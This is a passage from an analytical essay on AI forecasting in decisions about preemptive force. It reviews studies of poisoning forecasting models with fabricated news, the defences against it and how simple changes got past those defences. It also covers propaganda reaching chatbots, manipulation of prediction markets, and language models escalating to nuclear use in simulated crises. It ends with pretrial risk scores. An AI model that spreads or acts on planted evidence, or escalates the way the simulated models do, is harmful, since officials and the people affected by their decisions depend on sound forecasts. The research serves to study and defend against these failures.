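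Contradictory reports did not make the models cautious. When Zhang and Stadie gave the models two false articles that argued for opposite directions, 83% of the written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged about the direction. The typical forecast was almost twice as large as it was without the articles. During a crisis, when both sides are spreading false reports, a confident forecast from such a system might reflect only which report the system weighed more heavily.

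Average accuracy on the share-price questions did not show the damage from the manipulation. The manipulated forecasts got the direction right 52% of the time, compared with 48% before. When the false article happened to point the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%, and when it pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. The two effects cancelled out because the manipulator was guessing the direction. A government planning a military attack does not have to guess, because it knows which answer is false and can promote that answer every time.

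The false article also reversed 72% of seven-day forecasts, compared with 54% of 30-day forecasts, and preemptive force depends on shorter-term forecasts.

### How well the defences held

One defence is to have a model discard articles that look fabricated. In Zhang and Stadie's test, this reduced reversals from 74% to 23%, close to the rate without the article. Another defence is to run the system eight times on separate parts of the archive and report the median forecast, so that one false article can affect only one run. This reduced reversals from 82% to 14%. Simple changes to the attack got past each defence on its own. With both in place, the attack failed until Zhang and Stadie planted sixteen articles, which reversed 18% of opposing forecasts, compared with 9% without an attack.

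With no attack on the system under way, the combined defence changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% when the undefended system was run again. It also discarded 39% of the genuine news. The models could not check events that happened after their training, so they could not distinguish true surprises from invented ones. In one test, the filter alone removed 47% of the genuine new articles. The first true report that an army is about to attack would be such an article, so a government that filters strictly may miss it.

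Lu and Zhang had similar results. Accepting only well-known publishers stopped false articles from unknown websites, but failed completely once the articles carried a forged name. Making a separate forecast from each document and taking the median worked against one false article but not against five. A detector of machine-written text caught every article at first, but missed most after a small change in how a model wrote them.

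Splitting the archive requires control over it, so a system that searches the open web cannot do this. An intelligence agency controls its own archive, but the archive may contain radio messages that the opponent meant the agency to intercept and reports from agents whom the opponent has turned. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events with only one source, which would help in both settings if sources reporting the same event were independent of each other.

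### State-run websites and chatbots

Governments already publish false stories in bulk, and some researchers suspect that they do so partly to influence chatbots. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for including in its count answers that labelled a claim as disinformation. In their own test of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site.

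Their test used only 13 questions, but a far larger one supports the same conclusion. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda.

The risk depends heavily on the language and the subject. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, so a citation does not mean the assistant repeated a lie. Reading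 the local press before a crisis normally helps a forecasting system, but it may also expose the system to much more official material from the country it is trying to predict.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda references to data voids, meaning subjects that reliable sources have not covered. The Global Disinformation Index looked for such subjects and found that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. One of these claims was that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russian officials and added that it had found no independent confirmation. The French company Mistral's model answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

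The 70% says little about ordinary questions, because the researchers chose subjects with no mainstream coverage. But preparations for a secret attack are a subject of exactly that kind. Before the attack, the government planning it may be the only one publishing anything about the units involved. Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough, either. When the researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the sites almost disappeared from its searches, but 13 of 34 answers agreed with the false claim, compared with 10 before. (The difference is too small to show that the list did harm.)

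### Moving a prediction market

AI forecasters often use prediction-market prices, so an opponent could try to influence their forecasts by placing bets. In theory, this should not work for long, because a false price gives better-informed traders a chance to profit by correcting it. Early evidence supported the theory. In a 1998 experiment at racetracks, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets and later cancelled them, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

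Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on 817 markets on the website Manifold. They chose at random whether to push each price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered prices shrank from 10 points at the start to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Traders apparently took the new price as information about the event.

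Markets with more independent information recovered faster. In a week, prices moved 47% of the way back if Metaculus had the same question and 23% if it did not, although that difference could be due to chance. They moved back 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the others. The average market had only 27 traders, and most bets did not involve money that traders could withdraw, so a large Polymarket question would probably be harder to move. Results were similar, though, in a follow-up on markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars.

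Even a five-point change in the market price could push an AI system's forecast across a decision threshold if the system relied on that price. The US government cancelled a planned Policy Analysis Market in 2003, partly because of fears that terrorists would place bets to divert attention from their real targets. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market would not have taken bets on where or when terrorists would strike.

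Insiders can make a price more accurate, but their bets can also expose a government's secrets. *Why did Polymarket trading surge an hour before the Iran war started?* (Overton, 2026) reports suspicious trading and profits by newly created accounts just before the US and Israeli strikes. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* cites a firm's finding that the accounts it suspected won 98% of their bets. If those traders knew the plans, their bets revealed a military secret through the price. An opponent who noticed such surges could imitate one with a few large bets, either to hide an attack or to make one seem imminent.

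Bettors may also try to change the record of what happened. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had landed in an open area near Jerusalem. His report affected bets on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian describes death threats from bettors who wanted him to rewrite the report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says one message gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". If such threats worked, they would damage the data that developers use to score and train forecasting systems.

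### How states respond to being predicted

Gartzke argued that some wars begin when one government misjudges another, and better forecasts might prevent some of these. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay from a research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, cites a later study by Gartzke and Bryan Early, which found that countries with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be in military disputes with many deaths. Satellites reveal forces and make surprise harder, and AI forecasts could add to both effects. However, countries that can afford satellites differ from others in many ways, so the satellites may not be the cause.

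According to the essay, this benefit probably would not last, because a state that others can predict has a reason to become less predictable. It cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which governments that begin with no military secrets choose to create some, for example by varying how much they arm. Such secrecy removes part of the benefit of better prediction. If satellites can detect its tanks, a government may invest more in cyber weapons, which satellites can't detect.

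The essay concludes from this that better prediction would make war between a great power and a small one less likely, but would hardly change the risk of war between two great powers. Small powers often lack the resources that great powers have to create new secrets and decoys. But the essay also gives a reason to expect more wars against small powers. If a great power can predict how a small one will defend itself, attacking becomes easier. So better prediction might reduce wars that start from a misjudgement but increase wars that the stronger side expects to win easily.

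A reader of the essay commented that leaders sometimes fight for domestic reasons, such as uniting the country behind them, so a forecast that they will lose may not stop them. This is a fair criticism of the essay's whole approach, which treats each state mostly as a single decision maker.

An opponent who knew the decision threshold could exploit it too. If a government is known to act at 40%, the opponent can prepare until the forecast reaches 35% and then wait. A third country that wanted a war could plant evidence to raise the forecast to 40%. A government therefore has good reason to keep its threshold and its model's inputs secret, although this makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the system works.

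### What laboratory tests cannot show

Zhang and Stadie describe their attacker as the weakest that an open news archive allows. That attacker knows the question and publishes articles, but can't see the system's searches or learn whether the attack worked. A determined intelligence service might have a copy of the model to practise on, an informant who describes how analysts use it, and years to build a false source's reputation. It can also move real soldiers so that satellite photographs support the false reports. No experiment described here combined such methods, and none tested forecasts of a surprise attack.

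The defenders in these experiments were also weak. The systems had no classified reports, counterintelligence officers, or analysts who could telephone someone near the border. An agency with all of these would catch some of the articles that fooled the models. The reversal rate for a government could therefore be higher or lower than the 74% and 82% found here.

More realistic tests are hard to run. Zhang and Stadie did not try their attack on the live web because they would have had to publish fabricated financial news. An intelligence agency could test its own system by having one team deceive another, but that team could try only the tricks it thought of. Real cases are also an unreliable guide, because outsiders mostly hear about deceptions that somebody exposed. If an opponent has fooled a system without being caught, the system's record will look no worse until the opponent attacks.

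## How people and language models act on warnings

A government can misunderstand an accurate forecast, or understand it and still act unwisely. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama, who ordered the raid, later called it a "55-45 situation".

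Believing a forecast, wanting to act on it and acting are three different outcomes. An official who accepted the 60% estimate could still have opposed the raid for fear of a clash with Pakistani forces, and one who accepted the 40% estimate could have supported it because the chance might not come again. Neither had the authority to order it. Most experiments measure only one of these outcomes, and readers can easily mistake the result for evidence about the other two.

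### What readers take "likely" to mean

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that produced the estimate, later discussed it in *Words of Estimative Probability*. According to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018), Kent had in mind about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues what the phrase meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If the government's threshold for acting had been 40%, people who agreed on the wording would have disagreed about whether the risk exceeded it.

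Kent wanted analysts to use a few expressions of probability consistently. In his example, an officer briefing on aerial photographs reports a new airfield, calls it "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" that the enemy will make it a strategic base. The first statement is a fact, the second a judgement about the present, and the third a forecast. Wark's later survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" and its equivalents mean but much disagreement about other expressions.

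Vague wording also affected the US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He thought they meant the odds were good, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018).

The current US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns a probability range to each of seven terms. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. This helps only if readers know the ranges, and even then one term can cover forecasts that call for different decisions. If the threshold for acting is 40%, forecasts of 25% and 43% fall on opposite sides of it, but an analyst following the standard would describe both as "unlikely".

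Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested lists of probability terms based on evidence about how readers interpret them. People understood these lists better than the ones US and British intelligence bodies were using. But any list with seven terms will still put quite different probabilities under the same word.

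### Numbers or words

Many intelligence officials have resisted expressing probabilities as numbers because they fear that "65%" looks more scientific than it is and will make leaders too willing to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them mid-career US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

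In the first experiment, people read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. A random half saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and the other half saw them as numbers, such as 65%. Everyone then rated their support for the action, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales. The table shows how support for acting changed when numbers replaced words.

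| Group | Scenarios | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 people online | All three | −0.45 |
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |

Numbers did not make any group more eager to act, and they made people more willing to wait. In the second group of officials, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is weaker. It comes mainly from a hostage rescue with middling odds, where support also fell by 0.92 in the first group of officials. The officials' support for the drone strike, the closest of the three to preemptive force, barely changed.

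Support could also have fallen because the numbers changed what people believed about the odds. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 75% will think the odds are worse when told "65%", and may support the action less without becoming more cautious. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether numbers lead people to consider risks more carefully or merely discourage them.

In their second experiment, participants estimated how likely 35 statements about world affairs were to be true, again in words or numbers. Those using numbers gave more extreme answers. Among officials, the average distance from 50% was 26 percentage points with numbers and 19 with words, and Brier scores were 14% worse with numbers. The gap in Brier scores shrank to 6% when the researchers scored the words as people usually understand them, and the better half of participants showed no significant difference.

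Numerical probabilities are riskier for an untrained person making an estimate than for a leader reading one. Training may help the person making the estimate. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied the probability judgements of 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved them.

### Deferring to an AI's identification

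People who understand an AI system's output must still decide whether to believe it. They may rely on the system more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject its advice when it deserves trust (algorithm aversion). In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

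Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

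People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, so the rate must have been higher when the advice disagreed. Among people who received AI advice, those least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer, compared with 29% for the moderately familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident about what it can do.

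Changing an answer could be reasonable, because many participants had little reason to trust their own judgement. In practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who did well in practice changed their answers less.

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it estimated that wrong AI advice changed a cadet's answer to the wrong one about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference among the civilians.

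The cadets' training may explain the result, but the comparison can't prove it, because West Point admits unusual people and the two surveys took place in 2022 and 2025. The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is less informative than it looks, because it appears to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

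Rejecting a machine's output can be as dangerous as trusting it. According to the same study, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner that the ship shot down in 1988, but the crew overrode the system.

These experiments measure belief, since nobody had to decide whether to fire. They also concern an object that already exists, so in the easier rounds a participant could check the AI's answer by looking at the wings again. An official who receives a 60% forecast of an invasion has nothing comparable to look at and may have to rely more on the system's reputation.

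### Public support for striking first

In survey experiments reported in "Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace" (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American adults whether they would support bombing the nuclear sites of a country close to building its first bomb. Support was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and were more likely to think attacking it would be immoral.

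The experiment varied the kind of country, not the stated probability of an attack, so a respondent's own estimate of the danger changed along with their moral view of the target. To separate the two, researchers would have to describe the same country to everyone and randomly assign each respondent a stated chance of attack of, say, 10%, 40% or 80%. The results would show whether support rises steadily with the forecast or jumps at some threshold.

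"Atomic Aversion" (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, varied the probability that a strike would work, rather than the probability of the threat. Americans read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. When conventional and nuclear strikes were equally likely to destroy it, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed as the nuclear one, about half preferred the nuclear strike.

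Neither experiment shows what leaders would do. Public support can make a strike politically easier, but a president may order one that most voters oppose or refuse one they favour.

### Language models asked whether to invade

Researchers can ask language models the same questions thousands of times. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, told models to imagine leading a nuclear-armed power and to rate from 0 to 100 whether they would order an invasion. He wrote five scenarios with 128 versions each and ran every version 100 times on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, collecting 64,000 answers.

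One scenario, called "preemptive war", closely resembles Iraq in 2003. Intelligence services warn that a country under sanctions "may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction", and advisers present a plan to seize its capital. Since nobody expects that country to attack soon, the war would be preventive rather than preemptive. The average score was 33, and 18% of answers were above 50. The table shows how each change affected the score.

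| Change in the scenario | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support rises from 25% to 65% | +24.0 |
| Chance of quick victory rises from 30% or less to 70% or more | +23.6 |
| Foreign condemnation becomes universal | −9.8 |
| Own military deaths rise from 1,000 or fewer to at least 10,000 | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths rise from 5,000 or fewer to at least 10,000 | −6.0 |
| Economic loss rises from 2% of GDP or less to at least 5% | −6.0 |
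| The opportunity will close soon | +2.7 (could be chance) |

Disturbingly, popularity at home mattered about four times as much as thousands of civilian deaths. But the ratio depends on the size of the changes Chupilkin chose, and a rise to 500,000 deaths might have had a much larger effect. More importantly for preemptive force, he never varied the chance that the other country would attack, so the results can't show whether the model would respond sensibly to a forecast.

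He also ran four other models, but only on a scenario about a neighbour leaving a great power's sphere of influence. He calls the results remarkably consistent across models. That is hard to accept, because the average score was 2 for GPT-4o and 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a better chance of victory lowered Sonnet's score by nearly eight points. A government using one of these models as an adviser could have received very different advice if it had chosen another model. All five models are now old, so the particular scores matter less than the size of the differences.

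### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Questionnaires measure something closer to the desire to act than to action, whereas in simulated crises, models choose moves that have consequences within the game. Studies from 2024 found that models tended to escalate in such simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, between pairs of models, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in seven kinds of crisis, including a dispute over resources and a fear that the other side would strike first.

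On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a move publicly and chose its real move in secret, and both sides' moves took effect at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on the study's scale, but the models saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers. The design records a model's beliefs separately from its actions, which makes it unusually relevant to warnings.

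| Model | Average forecast error | Games with tactical nuclear use | Times it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 64% | 2, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 79% | 1, by choice |

The accidents were part of the design. Nuclear moves had a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model intended, and only the side that made the move learned that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had twice chosen severe nuclear moves short of all-out war, and an accident raised each of them to the maximum. (Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe these outcomes as choices.)

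Models often identified a danger without changing their forecasts. Late in one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real nuclear strike, but it still predicted only another threat. Stated doubts did not always change a model's actions either. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and made a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. A government that tested only a model's forecasts would not find out whether the model acts on its doubts.

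Deadlines made the largest difference. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost to both rivals. The median of its most extreme moves was 175, roughly the level of nuclear posturing. When the scenario set a deadline, the median rose to 900 and GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of the scenarios may have contributed.

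If the effect is real, it matters for the legal idea of a last chance to act. An official who tells a model "this is our final opportunity" might get a recommendation to strike that the model would not otherwise have given, even if the probability of an attack had not changed.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that made the more extreme move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A real leader, unlike a player trying only to win, would also have to consider the millions of people who might die.

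### From an experiment to a command

Suppose a false AI warning convinces an official 20% of the time, a convinced official favours a strike 50% of the time, and an official who favours a strike gets one 10% of the time. A false warning would then lead to a strike in 1% of cases (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1). The aircraft experiments are evidence about the first number, and the surveys are evidence about the second. The third depends on who else must agree, and none of the experiments described here measured it.

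Online surveys show what changes an answer better than they predict how many people would give that answer in a crisis. Friedman and colleagues randomly assigned people to words or numbers, so the wording probably caused the difference in the hostage scenario. But participants who rate a rescue on a survey aren't risking anyone's life or hearing from lawyers, allies and rival advisers. The officials also responded less strongly overall, which is another reason not to assume that professionals will react as strongly as people online.

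Simulated crises can reveal faults in a model before a military command uses it, such as a tendency to escalate when someone mentions a deadline. They are much weaker evidence of what the command would do. Payne's models gave orders directly, while a real system would more likely advise people, who might ignore it, misread it or defer to it. Even the differences between his models are uncertain, because he ran only 21 games.

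A command can also require its staff to defer to the system. If staff had to treat every AI warning as true, the 20% in the example would become 100%, and false warnings would lead to strikes five times as often, even if nobody trusted the system more than before. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that something similar happened with Lavender in Gaza. It argues that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, testing individual operators for automation bias would have missed the commanders' decision, which mattered most.

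## The record of detention based on predicted danger

US judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release someone awaiting trial, and many of them see a computed risk score first. No government has launched nearly that many preemptive strikes. Detention is therefore the best place to study what happens when officials use force against people because of a prediction.

### How a pretrial score works

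The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known scores, came from data on about 750,000 cases. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an organisation that promotes the tool, lists nine factors, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed hearings. Each factor adds points. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of being arrested again, plus a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent arrest. The tool does not use race or sex.

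For example, a current violent charge adds two points towards the violence flag, being 20 or younger adds one, and another pending charge adds one. Four points are enough for the flag, so a 19-year-old with both charges gets it even with no convictions.

A score of 4 is not a probability forecast, because it doesn't state the chance of anything. Each local court system sets the decision threshold in its own table, which turns scores into recommendations such as release on a promise to return or release on cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to get out. Judges see the recommendation and may ignore it.

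### What people flagged for violence went on to do

Most people with the violence flag are not arrested for violence. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the US criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL, says that police arrested between 8.6% and 11% of them on a violent charge within six months of release. *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, 2019) puts the figure at 8%. In Chicago, 1% of flagged people were arrested for a new violent offence, compared with 0.5% of everyone else, according to the director of a local bail fund quoted in The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*.

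People flagged in Chicago had twice the usual risk of violence before trial, but the flag was still wrong about 99 of every 100 of them. The precision formula predicts this result because such violence is rare.

In NACDL's figures, the flagged group is close to the earlier 9% threshold, which applies if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a mistaken detention. No flagged group comes close to the 91% threshold implied by Blackstone's ratio.

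The score does better with less serious outcomes. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. About 8% of people with the lowest score for new crime were accused of one before their case closed, compared with about 40% of those with the highest. The violence flag was less accurate. In an earlier study of the Albuquerque area, which the paper cites, the flag scored 0.57 for how well it ranked people by risk, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

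Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* argues that critics misjudge these tools, which estimate relative risk and should be tested on how well they rank people. This argument is good when a score is used to decide who gets a reminder call before a hearing. It is weak when a score is used to decide who goes to jail, because a judge who jails the riskiest tenth of defendants still needs to know whether their risk is 8% or 80%.

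All these percentages cover only people whom judges released. If judges correctly jailed the most dangerous of the flagged people, the flag is more accurate than the percentages indicate.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 700 and holds 300. Police later arrest 140 of the 700, or 20%. If the judge had released everyone, police could have arrested anywhere from 140 to 440 people, depending on how many of the 300 offended.

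Suppose an algorithm would also hold 300 people, but release 100 of those the judge held. Nobody knows what those 100 would have done if released, so nobody can count the algorithm's mistakes.

The gap also affects training. A judge might release men with long criminal records only when their families come to court to vouch for them. If the data include the men's records but not whether their families came, a model trained on them will underestimate the risk posed by men with long records.

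The simplest remedy is to assume that people in jail would, if released, have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. This assumption fails whenever judges act on something nobody recorded, as in the example of the families.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm's choices with those of judges in New York City, where chance largely determines which judge gets which case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and let the algorithm choose ten of them to hold. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. Because the two judges' defendants were alike to begin with, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge if fewer of its 80 get into trouble.

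"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" uses data on 758,027 defendants and mainly measures whether they returned to court, because New York law required judges to consider only that. It estimates that an algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Both estimates come from re-ranking all defendants, including some whom judges had jailed, so they rely partly on an assumption about what those people would have done if released. The paper's comparison between judges doesn't need that assumption, but it can only test the effect of jailing more people, not of releasing people whom every judge jails.

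Later work also suggests that judges leave room for improvement. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

Researchers can also randomise whether judges see the score. Suppose each half of an experiment has 1,000 defendants, of whom 250 would offend if released without bail. If 190 people released without bail offend in the half without scores and 170 in the half with them, then judges with scores imposed bail on 20 more of the would-be offenders. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the 250, because random assignment makes that number about the same in both halves. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove the general result and apply it to the trial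 described below.

The unknown outcomes do not cancel out for an algorithm that decides alone, because no court has let one do so. Researchers can only calculate a range for how well it would perform. In that trial, the judge did not see a score in 943 cases. In 89 of these, the judge imposed bail although the score recommended release. We don't know how many of those 89 people would have offended without bail, so the range has to allow for any number from none to all of them. If the algorithm does worse than the judge even at the end of the range most favourable to it, the judge is the better decision-maker.

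Very occasionally, a court ruling makes it possible to test the predictions used to justify detention. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that New York had wrongly kept a man in a prison hospital after his sentence ended. The state then moved nearly 1,000 people in his position to ordinary hospitals, although its psychiatrists had thought them too dangerous for that. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for about four years, and fewer than 3% had to return to a secure hospital or prison. Without the ruling, the psychiatrists would not have learned how wrong they were. Many of the patients were middle-aged or older, however, so the results are a poor guide to the risk from young adults.

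### What judges did with the scores

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what an algorithm would do in a judge's place. When real judges get a score, the results are much less impressive.

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared more than a million cases from before and after the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The overall release rate rose only a little, and missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased. Simultaneous changes can affect a before-and-after comparison, but the loss of the initial gain is hard to explain except by the judges' habits.

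A recommendation can influence a decision separately from the prediction behind it. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received an explicit recommendation of leniency in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright attributes this to judges being able to point to the algorithm if someone they released committed a violent crime. A recommendation to strike could give a president the same protection from blame.

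The strongest evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Clerks numbered cases in order of arrival and calculated a score for each. They gave the official at the first hearing the score and a recommendation if the case number was even, and neither if it was odd.

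Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results. Officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. The table gives their decisions for people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime. (A signature bond is release on a promise to return.)

| | Signature bond | Low cash bail | High cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
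| Official saw the score | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Official did not see it | 58% | 19% | 23% |

Yet police arrested 28% of defendants for new crimes when officials had the score and 27% when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. Arrests for violent crimes, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness were also about the same.

Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The score may have distinguished poorly between defendants in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with bail. For the other 95%, the official's choice made no difference to the outcome, so even a perfect forecast would not have changed it.

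Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the score made decisions more accurate, using 1,891 cases from an interim stage of the trial. Officials agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not, but seeing it did not detectably reduce their error rate. Replacing officials with the score alone, or with a large language model, would have made decisions less accurate, mainly because the score would have imposed bail on more people who would have behaved without it. This seems to contradict the New York study, but the New York algorithm was a machine-learning model that used far more information than this score's nine factors. The trial is strong evidence against this score in this county, and weaker evidence about better models.

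In a later trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Triage Score* that judges were much harsher than the tool. When judges did not see the score, they imposed bail against its advice in 52.7% of cases and released people against its advice in 5%. In Wisconsin, the tool was harsher than the officials. Both states use the same underlying score, so the difference comes from local thresholds and judges.

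*Triage Score* also explains why a forecast of what happens without intervention is not enough. It divides defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble whatever the judge did, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only if released without bail, and those who would offend only if the judge imposed bail, perhaps because they lost a job in jail. A risk score gives the same high number to defendants whom bail would stop and to those who would offend either way.

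The raw Utah data are easy to misread. Among people the tool recommended releasing, police rearrested 9.8% of those whom judges released and 14% of those for whom judges set bail. Bail may have caused some of those crimes, or judges may have noticed who was riskier.

### Why one score can't be fair in every way

*Machine Bias*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2016, examined how COMPAS, a commercial risk score, rated more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk.

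Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that a rating meant nearly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups. Its numbers were correct, as were its critics'. Police rearrested 63% of Black defendants rated medium or high and 59% of white defendants with those ratings.

The reason is that the base rates differed. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. The problem is easier to see with a larger gap. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a perfectly calibrated score gives everyone either a 60% or a 10% chance of rearrest. To match the base rates, the score must give 60% to 800 people in the first group and 200 in the second.

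| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 60% | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, later offend | 480 | 120 |
| Rated 10% | 200 | 800 |
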